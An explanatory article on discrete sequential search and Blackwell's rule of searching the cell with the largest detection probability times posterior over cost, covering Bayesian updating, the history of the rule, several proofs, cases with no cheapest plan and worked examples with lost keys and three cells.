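# Discrete sequential search and the rule of detection probability over cost

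## What is the search problem, and what does the rule say?

Discrete sequential search is the problem of finding a hidden object by checking one place at a time, when each check has a cost, such as time, and may miss the object even in the right place. Suppose lost keys are either in a rucksack or in a cluttered desk in the same room. Searching the rucksack takes one minute, and searching the desk takes three. Either search can miss the keys, because they may have slipped into a lining or under papers, so a failed search makes a place less likely but doesn't rule it out. The owner has to choose where to look first and, after each failure, whether to search the same place again or switch to the other. The rule is to look each time in the place where the chance of finding the keys on that look, divided by the time the look takes, is largest.

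The same problem arises where much more is at stake. *Optimal Search in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson, 2020) lists searches by bomb squads, rescue teams and programmers looking for a bug, as well as the search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which cost an estimated 130 to 160 million dollars.

### Terms and assumptions

The target is what is being searched for, and each place where it may be is a cell (many papers use box, region or location). A look is one search of one cell, and it either detects the target or does not. The prior, p_i, is the probability, before any look, that the target is in cell i, and the priors sum to 1. The detection probability, q_i, is the probability that one look at cell i finds the target if it is there, and 1 - q_i is the overlook probability. The cost, c_i, is the time, money or computation that one look at cell i takes. Notation varies, and some papers use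 α for the detection probability while others use it for the overlook probability.

A plan is an ordered list of the cells to search until the target is found or the search stops. If every detection probability is below 1, no number of looks guarantees success, so a complete plan is infinitely long. The searcher can still choose the whole plan in advance, because the only new information during an unfinished search is that every look so far has failed. The searcher already knows that reaching the tenth look means the first nine failed. Norris (1962), in *Studies in Search for a Conscious Evader*, also concludes that the decisions can be made without randomizing or waiting for events.

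The goal is the lowest expected cost until the target is found. A plan incurs the cost of its first look for certain, the cost of its second look only if the first one fails, and so on:

expected cost = (cost of look 1) + (cost of look 2) × P(look 1 fails) + (cost of look 3) × P(looks 1 and 2 both fail) + ...

In the simplest case, the searcher already knows which cell holds the target. Finding it takes 1 / q_i looks on average, at an expected cost of c_i / q_i. If a one-minute look through the rucksack finds the keys half the time when they are in it, an owner who is sure they are there should expect to need two looks, or two minutes.

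The classic result assumes a single, stationary target and a searcher who knows the priors, the detection probabilities and the costs. Looks must be independent, so each look at the cell that holds the target has the same chance of finding it, regardless of earlier failures. This is a strong assumption if the keys have slipped through a hole in the lining, because every search then fails for the same reason. The result also assumes no false alarms, so a look at an empty cell always comes back negative. Moving between cells must add no cost, so a look at the desk takes three minutes whether the previous look was at the desk or the rucksack. Adding a cost for each move, called a switching cost, changes the problem considerably.

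### What a failed look does to the probabilities

The posterior is the probability that the target is in a cell, given the looks that have failed. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, turns the prior into the posterior. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) has an example with two cells, each with prior 1/2 and detection probability 1/2, and the same numbers work for the keys example.

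Suppose the keys go missing on 100 evenings. On 50 of them the keys are in the rucksack, and on the other 50 they are in the desk. One look through the rucksack finds them on 25 evenings. The look fails on the other 75, and on 25 of those the keys are in the rucksack. After a failed look, the posterior probability of the rucksack is therefore 25/75, or 1/3, and that of the desk has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. If the owner then searches the desk, where a look also finds the keys half the time when they are there, and fails again, both probabilities return to 1/2.

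In general, a failed look at cell i has these effects:

- the probability of cell i changes from p_i to p_i (1 - q_i) / (1 - p_i q_i);
- the probability of every other cell j changes from p_j to p_j / (1 - p_i q_i).

The divisor, 1 - p_i q_i, is the chance that the look fails. The probabilities of the cells not searched all rise by the same factor, so their ratios to one another don't change. If q_i = 1, a failed look reduces the searched cell's probability to zero, and if q_i is close to zero, it barely changes any of the probabilities. Norris mentions that Gluss, in earlier work on testing the parts of a complex system for a fault, assumed that an unsuccessful look left the probabilities unchanged. Under that assumption, a searcher would have no reason to leave a cell, however many looks there had failed.

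After many looks the arithmetic stays simple. Write m_i for the number of failed looks at cell i so far. The posterior of cell i is

p_i (1 - q_i)^(m_i) / D,

where D is the sum of p_j (1 - q_j)^(m_j) over all the cells. Only the number of looks at each cell matters. The order in which the searcher made them has no effect on the result.

### The rule in two forms

The rule says to look next in the cell with the largest value of

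(posterior of cell i) × q_i / c_i.

The posterior times q_i is the chance that the next look, if made at cell i, ends the search. Dividing by c_i gives the chance of success per minute or per dollar. The ratio also equals the posterior divided by c_i / q_i, the expected cost of finding a target known to be in that cell. A cell can therefore rank high because the target is likely to be there or because the expected cost of finding it there is low.

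The second form uses the prior and a count of failures. For a cell already searched m times without success, the index is

p_i (1 - q_i)^m q_i / c_i,

and the rule picks the cell with the largest index. The two forms always pick the same cell, because the only difference between them is the divisor D, the normalising constant that makes the posteriors add up to 1. D depends on the whole history of the search and has the same value for every cell at any given moment. Dividing all the candidates by one positive number cannot change which of them is largest. D also has a plain meaning: it is the probability that all the looks made so far fail.

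For example, the keys are equally likely to be in the rucksack or the desk, and the detection probability, the chance that searching the right place finds them, is 1/2 for both. Searching the rucksack takes one minute and searching the desk takes three. Each pair of numbers lists the rucksack first.

| Failed looks so far | D | Posteriors | Posterior × q / c | Index | Next look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
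| none | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.250, 0.083 | 0.250, 0.083 | rucksack |
| rucksack once | 0.750 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.167, 0.111 | 0.125, 0.083 | rucksack |
| rucksack twice | 0.625 | 1/5, 4/5 | 0.100, 0.133 | 0.063, 0.083 | desk |
| rucksack twice, desk once | 0.375 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.167, 0.111 | 0.063, 0.042 | rucksack |

In the second row, the desk is twice as likely as the rucksack, but under the rule the owner should still search the rucksack again, because a look there takes a third of the time. Searching the most likely place is sound advice only when all the cells have the same detection probability and the same cost. Even with equal costs, the best next look may not be in the most likely cell. For two such cells, Norris shows that the searcher should look in cell 1 next whenever its probability is above q_2 / (q_1 + q_2). If a look at cell 1 succeeds nine times in ten and a look at cell 2 only three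 times in ten, that threshold is 0.25, so it can be right to start with cell 1 even when the target is probably in cell 2.

The index form is also easier to work with. A failed look changes every posterior but only one index, that of the cell just searched, which is multiplied by 1 - q_i. A searcher can therefore fix the whole plan in advance by sorting. In *A 2-Player N-Region Search Game*, Bram (1963) states the rule this way for looks of equal cost. The searcher computes p_i (1 - q_i)^m q_i for every cell i and every m ≥ 0, sorts the values in decreasing order, and takes the looks in that order. Since a cell's values fall as m grows, its first look always comes before its second.

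When two cells tie for the largest index, either is a correct choice, so a problem can have many optimal plans. In Lidbetter's case, where the two cells also have equal costs, a plan is optimal exactly when the two looks in each pair (one and two, three and four, and so on) go to different cells.

The rule requires every look to have a cost above zero. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) gives an example with two cells and a reward for finding the target. Looks at one cell are free, but the target is in the other with probability 0.9. The free cell's ratio of detection probability to cost stays infinite however many looks there fail, so a searcher following the rule would look there forever and never try the more likely cell.

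The rule is myopic, meaning that it considers only the next look and ignores what that look makes possible later. It still gives the lowest expected cost for the whole search, because each failed look in a cell lowers that cell's ratio of detection probability to cost, so a poor look cannot lead to a better one there. Myopic rules often do badly in other problems with many steps, where a poor first move can make a very good second one possible.

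### Who found it

Search theory began in 1942, when the US Navy set up a research group on anti-submarine warfare. The mathematician Bernard Koopman, the group's main contributor to the theory, worked on how to spread a fixed amount of effort over an area of sea. The problem of searching separate cells came later, and the case of perfect detection was solved first. When every q_i equals 1, one look at a cell shows whether the object is there, and the index reduces to p_i / c_i. Lidbetter traces this result to an exercise in Richard Bellman's 1957 book on dynamic programming, a method for solving decision problems step by step. The result is equivalent to a scheduling rule that Smith published in 1956, under which the jobs with the largest ratio of importance to duration go first.

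Several people independently discovered the rule for the imperfect case. Norris came to it through arms control, in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology technical report dated September 1962 about an inspector looking for a forbidden weapons operation while its owner watches and may move it between looks. Norris first solved the ordinary search, in which the target stays put and the probabilities are known, and proved the rule for any number of cells and unequal look times, crediting Pollock with the approach for two cells. Bram's January 1963 memorandum for the Navy's Operations Evaluation Group also concerns a hider who chooses the cell deliberately. The statistician David Blackwell had derived the rule by dynamic programming in unpublished notes, which Clarkson dates to 1962 and Matula reported in print in 1964. Black gave a proof using a diagram in 1965.

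Later authors disagree on whom to credit for the rule. Ross names Blackwell. Hall (1976), in *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, names Bellman, Blackwell, Black and Kadane. Assaf and Zamir (1985), in *Optimal Sequential Search*, call the rule Blackwell's "fundamental result". None of the three credits Norris, although Norris's report appeared two years before Matula's article.

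An auditor who suspects that a neural network has a hidden objective, meaning a goal that it acquired in training and that its users do not know about, faces a similar search problem. The cells are the network's layers or components, and each inspection uses computation and can miss the objective even when it is there. With estimates of the three numbers for each component, the rule would give the auditor an order of inspection, including when to inspect one component a second time before inspecting another for the first time.

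## Why does the ratio give the cheapest search?

A plan's expected cost is a sum over all its looks, but the rule chooses each look using only the detection probabilities and costs for that look. To prove that this is enough, Ross compared two neighbouring looks, Black turned the expected cost into an area on a diagram, and Frank Kelly treated the cells as slot machines. Each proof relies on different features of the problem, so a change to the problem can invalidate one proof but not another.

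### Swapping two neighbouring looks

Suppose a search has failed so far, and let p_i and p_j be the current probabilities that the target is in cells i and j. Under plan A, the searcher looks in cell i, then in cell j, and then follows a fixed list of further looks. Plan B is the same except that the first two looks are swapped. Ross proved a lemma that compares the two plans.

Under plan A, the searcher pays c_i for certain and c_j only if the look at i fails, which has probability 1 - p_i q_i. The searcher reaches the rest of the plan only if both looks fail. Since the target is in one cell, the two looks cannot both succeed, so the chance that both fail is 1 - p_i q_i - p_j q_j. Let F be the expected cost of the remaining looks, calculated from the probabilities that hold after both failures. Then

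cost of A = c_i + (1 - p_i q_i) c_j + (1 - p_i q_i - p_j q_j) F

cost of B = c_j + (1 - p_j q_j) c_i + (1 - p_i q_i - p_j q_j) F

F is the same in both lines, because the posteriors depend on how many looks have failed in each cell and not on their order. Subtracting gives

cost of A - cost of B = p_j q_j c_i - p_i q_i c_j.

The difference is positive, making plan B cheaper, exactly when p_j q_j / c_j is larger than p_i q_i / c_i. In either order, if the first look succeeds, it saves the cost of the second, so the cheaper order is the one with the larger expected saving.

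In the keys example, after two failed searches of the rucksack, the keys are in the rucksack with probability 1/5 and in the desk with probability 4/5. Searching the rucksack and then the desk takes 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 minutes on average. The reverse order takes 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.6 minutes. Either order finds the keys half the time, so the owner should start with the desk.

Ross's lemma also allows each cell to have its own reward for finding the target there. The rewards do not affect the comparison, because either order of the two looks has the same chance of earning each reward. The lemma requires the plan to have a finite expected cost, since the difference between two infinite costs is undefined.

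The swap works only if each look has the same cost in either position and the rest of the plan is unaffected. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) gives a version of the proof for a robot choosing camera views in a house, then lists how the robot's real task differs from the one in the proof. The cost of a view depends on where the robot is standing, so swapping two views changes the travel between them. One view can show several surfaces, so a failed view changes the chances of finding the object from other views. An object may lie close to several neighbouring surfaces, so the weights on the surfaces are not probabilities of separate places. The robot must also stop to verify each apparent detection, and a false one takes time without ending the search. The robot therefore uses the ratio as a rule of thumb and recalculates it after every view.

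The robot version of the proof also multiplies the chances of missing, as if the views were independent, which they are not when there is a single target. If two cells each have prior 1/2 and detection probability 1/2, the chance that a look at each will miss both times is 1/2, while multiplying the two chances gives 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. The swap still gives the same result, because neither figure depends on the order of the looks. In *Optimal Detection Search* (1975), Kadane and Simon proved that one interchange theorem covers both a single target in one of the cells and cells that each hold a target, or not, independently of the others. Their theorem also lets the searcher swap whole blocks of looks. The best order can be the same under the two assumptions, but the expected costs differ, so a searcher who multiplies the chances may predict the wrong cost.

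### From one swap to an endless plan

The lemma rules out any plan in which two neighbouring looks are in the wrong order. If looks never miss, this proves the rule. There are only finitely many orders in which to search the cells, so one of them must have the lowest expected cost, and (apart from ties) only the sorted order has no neighbouring looks in the wrong order.

If looks can miss, a plan never ends, and sorting it can take infinitely many swaps. Suppose the owner of the keys alternates between the rucksack and the desk, starting with the rucksack. This plan takes 6.5 minutes on average. The rule's plan, which searches the rucksack twice and then alternates, starting with the desk, takes 6.25 minutes on average. Swapping the second and third looks of the alternating plan saves 0.125 minutes. Swapping the fourth and fifth looks of the new plan saves another 0.0625 minutes, and each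 further swap saves half as much as the one before. The savings add up to 0.25 minutes, the full difference between the two plans, but no finite number of swaps turns one plan into the other.

An endless series of improvements need not lead to the cheapest plan, and a cheapest plan may not exist. A plan can also be very bad even though no swap improves it. If the owner searches only the rucksack, all neighbouring looks are in the right order, but half the time the search never ends.

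Ross fills the gap by first proving that a best plan exists. The proof uses a theorem that Strauch published in 1966 about decision problems in which no step earns anything, and it requires a finite number of cells and a cost above zero for every look. Ross then shows that a best plan can start with the cell that has the largest ratio. In Ross's problem, the searcher may give up, so it isn't obvious that a best plan ever searches that cell. Suppose a look there is worth its cost in expected reward, but no best plan ever makes one. Every failed look elsewhere raises the cell's probability, so a look there remains worthwhile and the searcher never needs to stop. But Blackwell's rule is the cheapest plan that never stops, and it begins with that cell, so the supposition is false. Some best plan therefore searches the cell at some point, and the searcher can move that look forward one place at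 a time without raising the cost.

When the searcher cannot give up, the proof can finish in a more elementary way. Any plan with a finite expected cost must search every cell infinitely often, because otherwise the target might be in a cell that the searcher never returns to. So the first look in the rule's plan appears somewhere in this plan, and finitely many swaps bring it to the front. More swaps bring the rule's second look to second place, and so on for the first n looks. No swap raises the expected cost, so the first n looks of the rule's plan contribute no more than the original plan's entire expected cost. This holds for every n, and the full expected cost of the rule's plan is the limit of these contributions as n grows, so the rule's plan costs no more than any other.

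This argument depends on all plans with a finite expected cost containing the same looks and differing only in their order. It fails if the searcher can choose between different kinds of look at one cell. In Clarkson's example, the target is in cell 1 with probability 0.6, and the searcher can search that cell quickly or slowly. A fast look takes 1 minute and has detection probability 0.4, and a slow look takes 1.64 minutes and has detection probability 0.64. A look at cell 2 takes 2.5 minutes and has detection probability 1.

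The fast look has the higher ratio, 0.24 against about 0.234. A plan that starts with a fast look, then searches cell 2, and then uses only fast looks has its looks in the right order and takes 3.8 minutes on average. Replacing the first look with a slow one reduces the average to 3.72 minutes. Swaps could not have produced this improvement, because they only rearrange the looks already in a plan. Clarkson uses the example to show that Kadane's 2015 proof, which applied the swap argument to cells with several kinds of look, is wrong.

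### The expected cost as an area

Black's proof, which Lidbetter presents in a 2025 review, compares the rule's plan with all the others at once. It uses a graph with the total cost so far on the horizontal axis and the chance that the target is still unfound on the vertical axis. The looks are rectangles standing side by side, each as wide as the look's cost and as high as the chance that the searcher reaches that look. The area of each rectangle is one term of the expected cost, so their total area is the plan's expected cost.

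Next, a straight line divides each rectangle, running from its top left corner to the point on its right edge that marks the chance that the target is still unfound after the look. For a look at cell i after m failures there, the triangle above the line has width c_i and height p_i (1 - q_i)^m q_i, which is the chance, judged before the search starts, that this look will find the target. Neither depends on when the look takes place. Every plan with a finite expected cost therefore has the same triangles in some order, and only the total area below the lines differs between plans.

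The first four looks of the rule's plan for the keys have these areas, in minutes:

| Look | Width | Unfound before | Unfound after | Slope of the line | Triangle | Piece below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rucksack | 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| rucksack | 1 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.688 |
| desk | 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.083 | 0.375 | 1.500 |
| rucksack | 1 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.344 |

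The sloping lines join end to end into one descending line that starts at a height of 1. The slope of each part is the height of its triangle divided by the width, or p_i (1 - q_i)^m q_i / c_i, which is the index. The best plan has the least area under the descending line.

Putting the steepest parts first makes the line as low as possible at every point. After the searcher has spent any given amount, the height of the line is 1 minus the total chance of success from the looks so far, with a part-finished look counted in proportion. If those looks included a shallow stretch while a steeper one remained, swapping the two would add more chance of success for the same cost and so lower the line. The area under the sorted line is therefore also as small as possible.

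The diagram isn't needed when all looks cost the same. If each look costs 1, the total cost after the k-th look is k, so the expected cost is the sum of k times the chance that the k-th look finds the target. This sum is smallest when the largest chances are paired with the smallest values of k. Bram's 1963 proof relies on this pairing of looks with whole numbers.

Each triangle's area is half the cost of the look times the chance that the look succeeds. The chances for all looks in cell i add up to p_i, so the total area of the triangles is half the sum of p_i c_i. In the keys example this is 1 minute for every plan. The area under the line is 5.25 minutes for the rule's plan and 5.5 minutes for the alternating plan.

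The area under the line is the expected cost when the searcher pays only half price for the look that finds the target. Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma in the Theory of Discrete Search*, used a result from statistical testing to prove that sorting by the ratio minimises this cost. As the triangles show, the successful look costs the sum of p_i c_i on average under every plan, so the same plan is cheapest whether the searcher pays all, half or none of the price of that look.

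The searcher must also be able to follow the sorted order, which requires each cell's first look to come before its second. This holds here because a cell's ratio falls with every failed look. If a later look can have a higher ratio than an earlier one, as when a first look only prepares for a second, the searcher has to evaluate several looks together.

### Cells as slot machines

Kelly's argument appeared as a comment on a 1979 paper by John Gittins, and Clarkson works through it in detail. Kelly treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player faces several slot machines, called arms, and plays one at a time. Each arm is in a state that the player can see. Playing an arm earns a reward that depends on its state, and may then change that state. The other arms do not change. A reward received at time t is multiplied by θ^t, where the discount factor θ is between 0 and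 1, so it is better to collect large rewards early.

Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that the best strategy is to calculate a number for each arm, now called its Gittins index, and always play an arm with the largest. An arm's index depends only on that arm. Scully and Terenin (2025) prove the theorem in *The Gittins Index* and apply it to problems such as scheduling jobs in a queue.

Kelly's version treats the search as a bandit. It measures all the chances from the start of the search, because a failed look changes the posteriors of all the cells, including those not searched. Each cell is an arm, and its state is m, the number of looks that have already failed there. The reward for the next look is p_i q_i (1 - q_i)^m, the chance, judged at the start, that this look will find the target. Looks elsewhere do not change this reward. The time taken to play an arm is the cost of the look.

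It remains to show that collecting these rewards early is the same as searching cheaply. Let C be the total cost up to the end of the successful look. If C is a whole number, then

1 + θ + θ² + ... + θ^(C-1) = (1 - θ^C) / (1 - θ),

and the left side gets closer to C as θ approaches 1. If C is 10 and θ is 0.99, for example, the sum is about 9.56. For θ close to 1, the expected cost is therefore close to the expected value of (1 - θ^C) / (1 - θ), and making that as small as possible means making the expected value of θ^C as large as possible. The expected value of θ^C is the sum, over all looks, of the chance that the look finds the target times θ raised to the total cost at the end of that look. This is exactly the player's total discounted reward.

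To find the Gittins index of a cell, compare it with an imaginary arm that pays a constant λ per unit of time. The index is the value of λ at which the player doesn't mind whether to play the cell or the imaginary arm. The player may intend to look at the cell once, twice or any number of times before switching, and the index uses the number of looks, b, that gives the best result. Write r for the reward from the next look, p_i q_i (1 - q_i)^m. The index is the largest value, over all b, of

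[r θ^c + r (1 - q) θ^(2c) + ... + r (1 - q)^(b-1) θ^(bc)] / [θ + θ² + ... + θ^(bc)],

where c and q are the cost and detection probability of the cell. The top is the discounted reward from b looks, and the bottom is the discounted time that they take.

The best choice is always b = 1. The first look has the ratio r θ^c / (θ + θ² + ... + θ^c), and each later look has the ratio of the look before it multiplied by 1 - q. The ratio for b looks together is a weighted average of these falling ratios, so it cannot be larger than the first. A myopic rule, which considers only the next look, is therefore enough. In the keys example, with θ close to 1, the first look in the rucksack has a ratio of 0.25 per minute. Two looks together have a ratio of (0.25 + 0.125) / 2, or about 0.19 per minute, and three have about 0.15.

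As θ approaches 1, the numerator of the ratio for a single look approaches r and the denominator approaches c, so the Gittins index becomes p_i q_i (1 - q_i)^m / c_i, the same index as before. For smaller values of θ, the index favours shorter looks slightly more than the rule does. If θ is 0.9, the first look in the desk, which takes three minutes, has an index of about 0.075 instead of 0.083. When all the looks take the same time, discounting multiplies every index by the same factor, so the order is the same for any θ.

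The theorem of Gittins and Jones does not require an arm's rewards to fall, so Kelly's argument also covers cells where later looks are better than earlier ones. In those cells, b = 1 may no longer be the best choice.

### When no cheapest plan exists

In the classic problem, with finitely many cells and fixed costs and detection probabilities above zero, there is always a cheapest plan. Each cell's index shrinks towards zero as looks fail, so only finitely many looks have an index above any given positive number. Sorting the looks by index therefore puts only finitely many ahead of any given look. The resulting plan has a finite expected cost because it costs no more than searching every cell once per round until the target is found. If earlier rounds have failed, each round of that search finds the target with a probability of at least the smallest q_i, so its expected cost is at most the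 cost of one round divided by the smallest q_i. For the keys, this limit is 4 / 0.5 = 8 minutes.

Free looks can make a cheapest plan impossible. In Ross's free-look example, cell 1 is the free cell, which holds the target with probability 1/10, and a look there has detection probability 1/2. A look at cell 2 costs 1 and never misses, and finding the target in either cell earns 10. Suppose the searcher makes n free looks at cell 1, then looks in cell 2, and then, if necessary, returns to cell 1 until the target turns up. The searcher always earns the reward in the end, and pays for the look at cell 2 unless one of the n free looks succeeds. The expected gain is

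9.1 - 0.1 × (1/2)^n.

The gain is 9 with no free looks at the start, 9.05 with one and 9.075 with two. Each additional free look raises the gain, which approaches 9.1 but never reaches it. The only plan that can't be improved by adding a free look at the start is to look in cell 1 forever, and its expected gain is 1. Ross's existence proof fails here because it relies on endless searches having infinite cost, and an endless series of free looks has zero cost.

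A cheapest plan may not exist even when every look costs something, if the costs can shrink towards zero. Kadane gives an example with two equally likely cells, in which each look has its own cost and its own chance of success, again judged from the start. The j-th look at cell 1 succeeds with probability

(1/2) e^(-λ) λ^(j-1) / (j-1)!,

where λ is any positive constant. These chances add up to 1/2, the prior of the cell. The cost of the j-th look is j / (j+1) times its chance of success, so the ratios are 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, falling towards 1 but always above it. In cell 2, every look costs 1 and the chances of success are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so no ratio is above 1/4.

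Every look at cell 1 has a higher ratio than any look at cell 2. Sorting by ratio would therefore put infinitely many looks at cell 1 before the first look at cell 2, which no list can do. By the swap argument, moving the first look at cell 2 one place later, behind another look at cell 1, always improves a plan. But a searcher who postpones it forever misses the target half the time, even though all the looks at cell 1 together cost less than 1/2. Plans can come as close as desired to the greatest lower bound on cost, but none achieves it.

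Kadane also gives the exact condition under which the sorted order is a real list, with only finitely many looks before each one. If the ratios in every cell fall with each look, they approach a limit, and that limit must be the same for all cells. In the example, the limits are 1 and 0, so the condition fails. It holds if every cost stays above some fixed positive amount, because the chances of success in a cell add up to no more than its prior, so they shrink to zero and the ratios do too. If the ratios can also stay level from one look to the next, and some look in one cell has a ratio equal to the common limit, then every other cell with an endless supply of useful looks must reach the limit too. Otherwise, infinitely many looks with higher ratios would have to come first.

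## What does the best search look like in a worked example?

When cells differ in detection probability, the rule can send a searcher to an unlikely cell first. Take a target that lies in one of three cells, with these numbers:

| Cell | Prior, p | Detection probability, q | Cost of a look, c | Expected cost if the target is there, c / q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.5 |
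| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.43 |

The target is most likely to be in A, but even if it is there, a look misses it four times out of five. At the start, the index p q / c is 0.5 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.1 for A, 0.3 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.12 for B and 0.2 × 0.7 / 1 = 0.14 for C, so the first look goes to C. Each failed look multiplies the index of the searched cell by its overlook probability, which is 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C.

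| Look | Index of A | Index of B | Index of C | Cell searched | Total cost | Chance of having found the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.120 | **0.140** | C | 1 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.100 | **0.120** | 0.042 | B | 3 | 0.380 |
| 3 | **0.100** | 0.024 | 0.042 | A | 4 | 0.480 |
| 4 | **0.080** | 0.024 | 0.042 | A | 5 | 0.560 |
| 5 | **0.064** | 0.024 | 0.042 | A | 6 | 0.624 |
| 6 | **0.051** | 0.024 | 0.042 | A | 7 | 0.675 |
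| 7 | 0.041 | 0.024 | **0.042** | C | 8 | 0.717 |
| 8 | **0.041** | 0.024 | 0.013 | A | 9 | 0.758 |

The plan begins C, B, A, A, A, A, C, A. It searches the least likely cell, C, first and doesn't search the most likely cell, A, until the third look.

After the look at C fails, the posteriors are 0.581 for A, 0.349 for B and 0.070 for C. After the look at B also fails, they are 0.806, 0.097 and 0.097. A is now so much more likely than B or C that even its poor looks are the best available, and the searcher looks there four times in a row. B and C are equally likely at this point, but C has the higher index because a look there costs half as much.

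### Why searching the likeliest cell costs more

A searcher might instead always look in the cell where the target is currently most likely to be. That plan begins A, A, A, B, A, A, C, because A remains the most likely cell until three looks there have failed. After 5 units of cost, its probability of having found the target is 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.064 + 0.24 = 0.484, against 0.56 for the rule. This plan is briefly ahead after 2 units, 0.18 to 0.14, because a searcher following the rule is then halfway through the two-unit look at B.

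Over the whole search, the rule's plan costs 7.04 units on average and the likeliest-cell plan costs 7.87, even if the searcher settles ties in favour of the cheaper cell. The average hides a trade-off, which appears when the expected cost is worked out separately for each place the target might be:

| Where the target is | Prior | Expected cost, rule | Expected cost, likeliest cell first |
|---|---|---|---|
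| A | 0.5 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 4.2 | 10.9 |

Half the time the target is in A, and starting there saves about 2.3 units. The other half of the time, the searcher wastes several looks on A and uses 2.2 more units if the target is in B, or 6.6 more if it is in C. On average, these losses outweigh the saving.

The best place to look first depends on both where the target is likely to be and how effective a look there is, and people go wrong when they consider only the first. The target is at A half the time, but a look there has only a 0.1 chance of ending the search. Putting A off also loses very little, because a target at A stays there and a quick check of C and B delays the looks at A by only 3 units.

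If the priors of B and C stay in a 3 to 2 ratio, the searcher starts with A only when its prior is above 7/12, or about 0.58, because only then does A have the largest index.

Ignoring the cost is a smaller mistake in this example. A searcher who ranks the cells by p q, the chance that the next look succeeds, starts with B, where that chance is 0.24. The searcher later returns to B too early. This plan costs 7.19 units on average, 0.15 more than the rule's plan.

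### Writing the plan down in advance

For these three cells, the sorting that fixes the whole plan in advance amounts to merging three falling lists of indices:

- A: 0.1, 0.08, 0.064, 0.0512, 0.0410, 0.0328, 0.0262, 0.0210, ...
- B: 0.12, 0.024, 0.0048, ...
- C: 0.14, 0.042, 0.0126, ...

The first fifteen looks are C, B, A, A, A, A, C, A, A, A, B, A, A, A, C. Someone who knew none of the probabilities could follow this list and do as well as a searcher who updated the posteriors after every look.

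One list is enough only because, until the search ends, the searcher learns nothing except that each look has failed. If a failed look could also turn up a clue, such as a footprint, that made a neighbouring cell more likely, seven looks that each did or did not produce a clue would have 2^7 = 128 possible histories. The best eighth look could be different in each, so the searcher would need a branching set of instructions instead of a list.

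### Two equal cells and a plan that repeats

The merged list for the three cells goes on forever, but it may settle into a pattern. The simplest case is the earlier pair of equal cells, each with prior 0.5, detection probability 0.5 and cost 1, where one failed look at each cell returns both probabilities to 0.5.

The repetition gives the exact expected cost, E. The first look costs 1. The second also costs 1, and the searcher makes it with probability 3/4. Both looks fail with probability 1/2, and the search then starts afresh with expected cost E. So

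E = 1 + 3/4 + E / 2,

which gives E = 3.5. For n cells with equal priors, the same detection probability q and a cost of 1 per look, Lidbetter gives the general formula n/q - (n - 1)/2, which is also 3.5 here. Alternating between the cells costs 3.5, and so does the order 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, which moves between them half as often. The tie lasts only as long as moving is free.

If the prior is lopsided, the searcher starts with repeated looks at the more likely cell. With a prior of 0.9 on cell 1, the searcher looks there four times, then once at cell 2, and alternates from then on. The posterior of cell 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.82, 0.69, 0.53 and 0.36, then alternates between 0.53 and 0.36. Norris showed that under the best plan for any two-cell problem, the posterior eventually enters a fixed range around the point where the two cells are equally good, and stays there. When both cells have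 detection probability 0.5, that range runs from 1/3 to 2/3.

### When does a plan repeat?

Matula answered this question in 1964. As Clarkson reports the theorem, some best plan eventually repeats a fixed block of looks if and only if

log(1 - q_i) / log(1 - q_j)

is a rational number, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, for every pair of cells i and j. The priors and costs do not appear in the condition. They affect only the length of the opening phase and the order of looks within the block.

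The condition is necessary because of what one block does to the indices. If a block contains n_i looks at cell i, each pass through it multiplies the index of that cell by (1 - q_i)^(n_i). Suppose this factor were smaller for one cell than for another. The first cell's index would then fall further behind with every pass, until the rule left that cell alone for longer than a whole block, and the plan would no longer be repeating. So the factors must all be equal, and taking logarithms gives

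log(1 - q_i) / log(1 - q_j) = n_j / n_i.

Conversely, suppose there are whole numbers k_i for which (1 - q_i)^(k_i) equals the same number r in every cell. Multiplying any index in cell i's list by r then gives the index k_i places further down that list. So once the search has reached every cell, the merged list has the same order of cells between any value x and r x as it does between r x and r² x. If the searcher always breaks ties the same way, the plan repeats every k_1 + k_2 + ... looks.

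A best plan can repeat even when the cells differ. Lidbetter has an example with detection probabilities 1/2 and 15/16 and equal costs. Four failed looks at cell 1 multiply its index by (1/2)^4 = 1/16, and one failed look at cell 2 also multiplies its index by 1/16. If the two indices are equal at the start, the searcher can repeat the block 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 forever. *Discrete Sequential Search with Positive Switch Cost* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a best plan to repeat when moving between cells costs extra.

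### Why the three-cell plan never repeats

In the three-cell example, the overlook probabilities of A and B are 0.8 and 0.2. A repeating plan would need positive whole numbers a and b with 0.8^a = 0.2^b. Multiplying both sides by 5^a gives 4^a = 5^(a-b). This is impossible because 4^a is even, while 5^(a-b) is either odd or, if b is larger than a, less than 1. The plan therefore never repeats.

The irregularity appears in the number of looks at A between consecutive looks at B. The first nine of these counts are 7, 7, 7, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8. A failed look at B divides its index by 5, and the searcher returns to B only when A's index has fallen by a comparable factor, which takes log 0.2 / log 0.8, or about 7.21, looks on average. This average is irrational, so the plan never repeats. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) proves that between consecutive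 looks at one cell, a plan that follows the rule makes no more looks at another than the ratio of logarithms rounded up, which is 8 here.

The known limit on the gaps between looks at a cell also helps in calculating the expected cost. When the sequence of looks does not repeat, there is no short equation like the one for E, so the searcher has to add the terms of an infinite sum. The first 40 looks of the three-cell plan contribute 7.036 units, and only about one search in a thousand lasts longer. The limit gives an upper bound on the sum of the remaining terms, so the searcher can stop adding when that bound is small enough.

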